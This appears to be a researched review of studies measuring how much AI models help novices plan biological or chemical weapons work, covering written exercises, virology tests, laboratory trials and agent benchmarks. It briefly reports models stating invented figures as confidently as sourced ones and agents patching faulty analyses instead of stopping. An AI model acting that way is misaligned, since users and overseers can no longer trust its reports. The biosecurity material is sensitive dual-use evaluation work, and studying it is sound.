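Anthropic reported that trial when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It hired outside contractors, whom it describes as novices, and gave groups of eight to ten of them up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%. The group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every plan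 had critical failures.

Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of five times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would add significantly to it. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only four times as high, short of the five-times threshold. If raw uplift means the difference between the averages, the maximum was 0.75, also short of the threshold. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out that the model could significantly help novices.

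The later trials used people with much more training. Anthropic ran a virology trial with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 and repeated it with newer models. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure that scientists had already published. The rubric had 96 points and 18 possible critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

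| Model | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, assisting a biologist | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, assisting a biologist | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, assisting a biologist | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet, but none of them produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol still had two critical failures. By definition, one critical failure is enough to make a protocol fail, so cutting the average number from 6.6 to 4.3 did not make any protocol work. Average scores can therefore improve for some time before anyone succeeds, and successes may then rise quickly as the last few mistakes disappear.

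Trends are also hard to identify in such small groups. People using Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three. Chance differences between two groups of ten could matter as much. The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent were about as good as those the biologists wrote with its help. This suggests that the biologists' training added little to the written protocols, although five attempts are too few to be sure.

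Anthropic also asked ten biologists to spend up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview on a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Outside experts found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. In some cases the model had elaborated a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the lone biologists with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. All five plans had critical gaps.

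In September 2026, Anthropic added some of its own science and engineering fellows to its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows reported that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that produced useful answers. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors forward. This is directly relevant to the novice threat model, even though the fellows were better trained than the novice it describes.

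Anthropic has used a harmless task to test whether AI can substitute for specialist knowledge. Biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. With Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Specialist knowledge seems to have mattered little in this exercise. However, all the generalists had doctorates, so the exercise is better evidence about expert teams than about beginners.

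The series continued with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with two research scenarios. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so how much participants thought the model helped was a poor guide to whether their plans would work. Mowshowitz, who writes a commentary on AI, agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the CB-2 threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that made a decisive difference.

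#### Who grades, and who can check

Anthropic designs these trials, chooses the participants and decides what to publish, although outside experts do much of the grading. In 2025 it said that it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with its testing partners. The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of why a weapons plan failed could help someone fix it. But it also means outsiders cannot check whether a "critical failure" would really have stopped the plan from working, or whether the graders missed other critical failures.

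MCNAIR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare specialists, but they objected that so much depended on so few people. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the expert evaluations. They also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outside reviewers access to assess other kinds of risk.

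Grading can be unreliable even when the questions are short. In 2025, Anthropic tested its models on 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte staff had written. Claude Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of them, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18. Anthropic put little weight on the comparison because the human graders' scores varied.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

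Automatic marking avoids that problem. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues at SecureBio and other institutions published in 2025, has become a standard question set for this purpose. It covers practical problems in virology and combines text with images. Each question lists several statements, and a test-taker scores only by selecting all the true ones and no false ones.

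Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study scored higher than 94% of the experts. Model scores have risen since, and Anthropic reports 57% for Mythos Preview and 58% for Mythos 5.1.

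The marking rule makes differences in knowledge look larger than they are. Suppose that every question has six statements and that a test-taker judges each one independently. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get all six right about 22% of the time, roughly the experts' score. Someone who judges 91% correctly would do so about 57% of the time, roughly Mythos Preview's score. On these assumptions, an expert who scores 22% still judges most statements correctly, and the model's lead may reflect a moderate advantage on each statement. The strict rule has some justification, because one wrong belief can ruin an experiment.

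In 2025, Anthropic called the virology test saturated, meaning that it no longer provides useful information, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored above the expert average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were approaching perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind, but treated the virology test as an exception. The two positions are compatible, because the test can still rank models, which have room to improve on it, but can no longer show that a leading model knows less than an expert.

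The leading models can now answer many of the questions on written tests. This makes the tests much less useful for safety assessments, because low scores were the most informative results. Researchers now have to find out what a novice does with the answers.

### Novices with AI on eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, tested this directly, though only on a computer. They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Over two months, ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science worked through written questions from six sets, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer problems and coding tasks from the other two sets.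 Each usually did one task, with or without AI.

Participants had much more time than in most earlier studies, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the answers. The control group could search the web but not use AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, making them about three and a half times as accurate as the control group. The headline result puts this at 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare right answers with wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the 5% is taken as fixed, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between about 12% and 27% with AI. The improvement is large by any of these measures, but the novices with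 AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

The assisted novices did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. They averaged 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for the control group, and 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens, compared with 10.4%. Expert scores were available for four sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three of them. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology questions and 31.0% on those about pathogens. They scored higher than the assisted novices in molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

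The comparison with experts is less striking because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. The result shows that a beginner with AI can answer some difficult questions better than an expert working quickly without it. An expert with the same models and time might do better than either.

#### The exception

The eighth set, a long virology problem, showed no benefit from AI. The control group averaged 58.2% and the group with AI 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the most relevant scientific paper, so the task tested reading more than research. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is of no use on such problems. It fits the view that much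 of AI's value to a novice comes from finding the right information, and that AI helps less once the novice has been given it.

*Novice Uplift*, a blog post written with AI assistance, argues that this was the only set sensitive enough to test dual-use abilities or the models' safeguards. That probably goes too far, because practical virology knowledge is also dual use. The argument is stronger against the study's finding that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty with safeguards. If most of the questions were harmless enough for the models to answer normally, few participants would have met a refusal. In addition, the percentage counts everyone whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, whether or not they got past a safeguard.

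#### When the model does better alone

On most test sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who used AI, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could offer. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' average. On LAB-Bench, a test of laboratory research skills, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%.

About 83% of participants made some attempt to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers of different models. But participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. When a model knows much more than its user, the user's corrections can easily make an answer worse. Deference is therefore an advantage on questions that models answer well, but it would become a weakness wherever the model was confidently wrong.

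The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on open-ended problems. A simpler possible explanation is that a few participants found questions from this set posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

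Participants in both groups were overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, people with AI scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% in the control group. AI thus made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy. Overconfidence matters more in a project where each step depends on the one before than in a test, where a mistake loses one mark, because a person who feels certain has no reason to check for errors that would affect later steps.

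The study is still the best public evidence that AI helps novices with difficult biological questions. The improvement was large and appeared across most of the sets, and the models were weaker than today's. The study's main limit is that the same ten participants gave nearly all the answers to the written questions. Some participants in the study also had experience testing language models, and ten other people without it might have gained less.

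### Chemical weapons

Zhang and colleagues set only biological tasks, as RAND and OpenAI had done in 2024. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes.

The trial with ten chemists that accompanied Mythos 5 is therefore a rare published result. Anthropic reports that the chemists with the model gained significantly over those who had only the internet, and that most rated its help as moderate. It calls the participants "non-experts", meaning chemists without a background in weapons. Their plans looked plausible on paper but ran into practical problems that the model could not solve. Reviewers also found that the model stated invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. They could tell the two apart only by working the figures out again independently, which novices,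 unlike chemists, generally cannot do.

Anthropic reported three chemistry experts' opinions of Mythos 5.1. Two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, the rating for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search. An average would mean little with only three experts who disagreed so widely.

### From an answer to an act

An attacker with a perfect plan would still have to do the physical work. Anthropic describes written trials as substantially weaker proxies for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It says that even a protocol that earned full marks in its virology exercise would leave a significant gap between protocol and execution, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. It also intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it now doubts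 that good scores indicate designs that would work.

A written test can also underestimate how much AI helps. Someone working in a laboratory can tell the AI what went wrong and ask again, but someone writing a plan gets no such feedback before it is graded. Written tests could therefore err in either direction, and only trials in which novices do the physical work can show which. In the largest such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices with AI got further through their protocols but were not significantly more likely to finish.

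## Laboratory trials with novices

Active Site, the research non-profit that ran this trial, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. In the summer of 2025, it brought 153 people with little lab experience to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Each could work for up to 156 hours, about ten times as long as the biologists had in Anthropic's virology exercise.

### How the Active Site trial worked

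An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in ability, patience and other traits, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other scientific and technical subjects, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. They fit the companies' definitions of a novice, but many probably knew more biology than the average person.

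The trial had five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks and a final measurement task. The core tasks stood in for the main steps of a demanding virology procedure. The organisers used low-risk materials and chose tasks that did not combine into one workflow, so that completing all of them produced nothing dangerous.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment, and pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but had to work alone and without help. The internet group could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the same sources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers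 that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

The team registered its main measure of success in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial ended, the team lowered the pass mark for one core task because the original mark was unrealistic given the materials available. It did so before learning who was in which group, so it could not have deliberately skewed the result. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design.

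### The results

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
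| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Final measurement task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The first core task came closest, with a P-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group completed that task, compared with 63% of the other group, a significant difference. The AI group also completed it about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. This is the trial's best evidence that AI helped with physical work, but it is only moderately strong because the team compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one difference may look significant by chance.

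The completions also show how much individuals differed. Participants had to pass the first core task before attempting the third, so anyone who passed both the second and the third had completed the sequence. If success at those two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have passed both. The actual numbers were four and five. With so few people this is only a hint, but it fits the earlier point that a capable minority accounts for most of the successes in multi-stage projects.

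### Why a null result leaves room for a modest effect

A null result (no statistically significant difference) may only mean that the study was too small, as with the planning exercises of 2024. Only nine people in the whole trial finished, so one or two lucky participants could noticeably shift the comparison between the groups. If two more people in the AI group had finished, AI would have appeared to help slightly.

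If AI makes completion 1.4 times as likely, and the internet group's 6.6% is the true rate without it, about seven people in the AI group should have finished. Chance alone would still produce four or fewer about 15% of the time, so the result is quite compatible with an effect of that size. A doubling is much harder to reconcile with the result. About ten people should then have finished, and four or fewer would do so only about 2% of the time. These figures make the data look more decisive than they are, because the 6.6% itself rests on just five people finishing. Allowing for uncertainty in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without it, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

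The team chose the number of participants to detect a much larger effect, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the completion rates it saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold effect on completion with the same kind of test, Active Site would have needed about 1,300 people in each group.

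#### Pooling the tasks

The team fitted a statistical model that pooled the five tasks and accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. From this, the team estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%.

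The estimate is informative, but the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and researchers who choose a method late can unintentionally pick one that gives more favorable results. This is less of a concern because other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled results. The estimate of 1.4 also covers only one task, while an attacker would need to complete several. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

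The team also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people got through each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. (The figure is 16 of 17 in Active Site's shorter summary, where the steps are counted differently.) The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence that AI helps than a lead in 21 of 22 separate tests would be. Everyone who reached the fifth step of a task had passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for the rest of the task. When the team analysed progress through each task as a whole, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

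AI thus seems to have helped people start and get further, with no visible effect on how many finished. In a real plot, partial progress would do no harm by itself, but it could matter for someone with more time, because a person who fails at a late step has less left to learn than one who never began.

#### A surprise to the experts

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of four. The trial may be too small to exclude a modest effect, but it is strong evidence against an effect as large as the median forecast.

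The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. They expected more than four times as many unaided beginners to succeed as did, contrary to some people's suspicion that specialists exaggerate how hard their craft is to learn. The 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected the AI-assisted completion rate to rise slowly if the trial were repeated, to 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Whether these forecasts are too low depends largely on why the 2025 models helped so little.

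### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to try to determine whether participants failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models' advice was misleading. Better models could change the results a lot if bad advice was the cause, but would change little if the cause was a lack of manual skill.

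They focused on one core task, in which participants had to choose an approach at the computer and then carry it out by hand. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis judged that 56 of them had requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. It therefore looked as though the other 44 had known what to do but could not do it.

According to the notebooks, many participants had requested several options at once, some right and some wrong, and then used a wrong one. In their last attempts, 31 of the 60 followed an approach that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. These 31 made up most of the 48 who failed. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, twice the 20% implied by the original count.

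Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the 31 who did not choose a workable approach might have failed in the lab anyway. The people who chose well may also have been more careful or better prepared, in which case 41% is too high for the rest. If all 60 had chosen a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. A group with perfect advice would probably have had a number of successes between those two figures.

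The models often made errors on this task in the transcripts, though not every wrong choice came from AI, since beginners can also make mistakes without advice. The internet group, which had no AI to mislead it, did about as well. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to get them right, so the models seem to have made people faster at this task but not more accurate.

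The reanalysis also compares the old models with those of 2026, which no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may especially help beginners, who often don't know the right terms or which details to mention. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but their evidence is about the quality of the advice. Seventeen people failed even with a workable approach, so another trial is needed to find out how many more beginners would finish with better advice.

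#### How participants used the models

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of its members uploaded images for them to examine. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that watching a demonstration may convey some physical skills better than text does. This supports the sceptics in the dispute over tacit knowledge, but it also shows that a beginner can get some of that knowledge from a public video without an in-person teacher.

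As the weeks went by, participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

Heavy users of AI did no better than light users on the first core task, the only one with enough successes for the team to check. One explanation is that using AI well takes skills that four hours of training did not provide. Another is that people asked more questions when they were struggling, which would hide any benefit of asking. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the organisers assigned access to AI at random but participants decided how much to use it.

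### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier and much smaller study came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons research. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure that took about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each could make two attempts.

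On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group completed the procedure, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After the second attempt, the totals had risen to four in the AI group and three in the internet group. Chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three people in the AI group and two in the internet group. The AI group was ahead in each comparison, but by no more than two people. Even the largest gap, three against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference.

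Specialists also helped participants who were stuck, for example by writing another prompt with them. This was sensible in a pilot meant to test how to run such a study, but it probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy to show a clear difference between the groups, since most people managed it without AI. Active Site's tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished. A trial is most sensitive when a fair number of participants succeed and a fair number fail, and researchers can hardly know in advance which tasks will produce that mix.

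The pilot's observations of how people worked with AI may be more useful than its scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Most found it distracting and went back to written instructions. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

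Romero-Severson and colleagues argue from this experience that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much, and should instead record in detail where novices go wrong and how AI changes their behaviour. The Active Site trial offers some support for this, since its transcripts were more useful than its P-value for explaining the missing uplift. But detailed records cannot replace a control group. About as many people succeeded in Active Site's internet group, and without that comparison the AI users' successes would have seemed to be due to AI.

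The paper says only that its results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's summary goes further and presents the findings as showing ways AI can raise novices' skills. A study of ten people is too small to support the stronger wording.

### Unpublished British studies

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own laboratory studies but has published little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) refers to research on how using AI affects people's success at wet-lab tasks, and says more results will follow. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI.

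The British results may not contradict the Active Site trial, though they seem to. Some novices in that trial also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and others succeeded without it. To tell whether the British studies found more uplift, one would need to know how many people took part, what they had to do, and how a control group fared.

The institute did publish a comparison for written work. Non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Institute staff then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the grading, which makes it more credible than a purely written assessment, but the novices themselves only wrote protocols. The gain is similar to the one Zhang and colleagues measured on written questions, and much larger than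 any in the Active Site trial. Together, the three studies suggest that AI in 2025 had a large effect on beginners' written work and a smaller effect on their laboratory work.

### Slow trials and fast models

Laboratory trials take so long that their results apply to old models. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) reported the plans for the Los Alamos study in July 2024, and the results appeared 17 months later. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's participants were at work, and that study's results appeared in February 2026. When Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis that November, they still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The best public evidence on what novices can physically do with AI is therefore well over a year old.

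In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's organisers proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from model releases. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is far too short for a trial of this kind. The regular trials would check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide. If a trial showed that a released model helped novices more than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. The organiser acknowledges that this would not work for releases that cannot be reversed, including open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

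The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model with participants already recruited would add little. According to the post, the main shortage is of people who can run such studies, as this one took four people more than a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues start from the opposite position but suggest a similar compromise, in which researchers would use a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps or misleads people, then turn those moments into tests for each new model.

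### How the trials differ from a real plot

In several ways, participants had it easier than an attacker would. The organisers gave them a safe, fully equipped laboratory stocked with what they needed, so they didn't have to acquire materials or set up a workplace. The organisers also simplified some of the tasks. Participants had no reason to hide their work. They could submit samples for assessment and find out whether they had succeeded, while an attacker working alone might not discover a failure until much later, if at all. The models had no safety classifiers, so participants didn't have to get around refusals.

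Other conditions made the work harder for participants. They could work only in four-hour sessions on weekdays, and the rules forbade them to study the tasks or use their AI tools between sessions. They had eight weeks, while a determined person might persist for months or years. They earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, a much weaker motive than a cause someone would kill for. They also could not ask another person for help, choose a different project that suited them better, or use models and tools that came out later.

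The factors in these lists affect the success rate of both groups, but they don't necessarily change the ratio between the groups, which is the measure of uplift. They therefore don't establish whether the measured uplift is too high or too low. A stocked laboratory and harmless materials raise both groups' success rates, so fewer than the 5% to 7% who finished would probably succeed if the same people had to arrange everything themselves, in secret, in the same eight weeks. More time and stronger motivation would increase that share.

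That ratio depends more on the quality of the models and on how well people use them. Better advice and more practice would probably raise it. According to METR's post, a trial might underestimate what AI can do in the world because participants may be slow to learn how to use it well, and because other people may need months to build useful tools on top of a model. The stocked laboratory may also have lowered the ratio by leaving out planning and other desk work, where written tests suggest that AI helps beginners most. Safeguards would lower the ratio in real life if they worked. The direction of the overall error is unknown, as the post acknowledges.

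The trials are also limited by their reliance on averages, since attackers would not be a random sample of students from the Boston area. They might be less capable, or include a rare person who is unusually able and persistent. To account for this, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rough rule that if a committed attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, researchers should give AI to at least 100 people to have some chance of seeing successes that occur 1% of the time. Even then, they would see only about one success and could say little about what set that person apart.

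The trials also provide less evidence about chaining steps together than the phrase "core sequence" suggests. Active Site's participants had to pass the first core task before attempting the third, but nothing they made in the second was used in the third, so an unnoticed flaw there could not spoil what followed. The four people who completed all three tasks with AI therefore showed three separate skills but did not carry one project from beginning to end. They also had to link the steps themselves, deciding what to ask and when, because the models they used mostly answered questions.

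## Tests of AI agents on linked tasks

An AI agent could link the tasks that Active Site's participants had to link themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an agent combines a language model's reasoning with planning, memory, outside tools and the ability to carry out complex work on its own. If a program it has written fails to run, an agent can read the error message, change the code and try again before the user knows anything went wrong.

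An agent can operate software that a novice never learned to use, and it can keep track of what comes next. But the novice sees less of the work and so has fewer chances to notice a mistake, which they might not recognise anyway.

### Why separate successes do not add up

The 35% success rate for a project of ten steps that each work 90% of the time assumes that nobody repairs a failure. Agents can repair some of their failures, and how much this helps depends on how many they notice. If an agent retries each failure it notices once, and the retry also has a 90% chance of working, the project succeeds about 90% of the time when the agent notices every failure and about 57% of the time when it notices half. Noticing half the failures therefore helps nearly as much as halving the failure rate at every step, which would give 60%.

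A coding mistake usually stops the program, which makes it easier to notice than a wrong reading of the data. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, a newsletter post by acribbs, reports tests of agents on routine computer analysis of biological data. Every model correctly declined to answer questions that the evidence could not settle. But when an analysis pipeline had faults that could not be properly fixed, the same models had routinely patched them instead of stopping. The post also cites a separate benchmark on which agents often chose the right tools and got valid intermediate results, then submitted answers that the data did not support. In a longer project, later steps would build on those unsupported answers.

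Physical work gives slower and vaguer feedback than software. A faulty program may fail within seconds, often with a message that points to the problem, while an experiment can take days to fail without showing why. The agent also needs a person or a robot to do the work and report what happened. If a beginner misdescribes a failure, the agent's advice will address the wrong problem. For reasons like these, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a paper on governance, ties the importance of a biological AI system partly to the user's expertise and partly to how far people can turn its outputs into something physical.

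### Agents in automated laboratories

Agents have run harmless experiments on automated equipment since 2023. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent built around OpenAI's GPT-4 as its planner. The planner could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and send instructions to laboratory machines.

In the main demonstration, Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist to carry out two widely used chemical reactions with materials they had laid out. It looked up the reactions, did the calculations and wrote a program for the equipment. The program contained a wrong command name, which Coscientist corrected after consulting the manual, and the new version ran. Chemical analysis found the intended products of both reactions. People moved the samples between machines by hand but made none of the decisions.

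Other tasks in the same paper went less well. When Coscientist had to identify three coloured liquids from measurements of the light they absorbed, it succeeded only after a prompt told it to think about how colours absorb light. In a separate experiment at a remotely operated laboratory, its code ran successfully, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, which no error message would have revealed. Boiko and colleagues took the bubble as a sign that remote laboratories need automated quality control.

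Later systems repeat the cycle of experiment and analysis many times. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments at the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run to search for new materials.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a larger project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments on making proteins without living cells, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, all to make one harmless protein. Once the model had the relevant papers and computer tools, it took three rounds and two months to cut the cost of making the protein to 40% below the previous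 best.

In a little over two years, agents went from carrying out textbook reactions to improving on a published record, though they did the latter under unusually favourable conditions. Before each GPT-5 experiment, a separate check rejected any design that the robots could not physically carry out. People also had to improve the protocols and handle materials, work that OpenAI says still needs experienced operators. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of a neighbouring field of chemistry, likewise describes most studies so far as demonstrations with narrow tasks, hand-picked tools and substantial human oversight.

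A search through thousands of mixtures can succeed even if most of them fail, because only the best ones count and the failures help the model choose the next batch. But when each step depends on the one before, a single failure can block the rest of the task. Success in automated optimisation is therefore better evidence that agents can learn from experiments than that they can complete a long sequence of steps.

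### ABC-Bench

Staff at SecureBio and Active Site built ABC-Bench, the main public test of agents on laboratory-related biosecurity tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. Two tasks draw on methods that manuals and papers explain well. One requires a design that a laboratory could use, and the other requires instructions for a laboratory robot. The third task is a dual-use problem with no published method. The agents could write and run code, and on some tasks they could search the web. A program marked their work and gave partial credit.

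For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience, who had at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

| Kind of task | Biologists' average | Range of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Design work with published methods | 33% | 70% to 100% |
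| Instructions for a laboratory robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |
| Dual-use problem with no published method | 22% | 39% to 78% |

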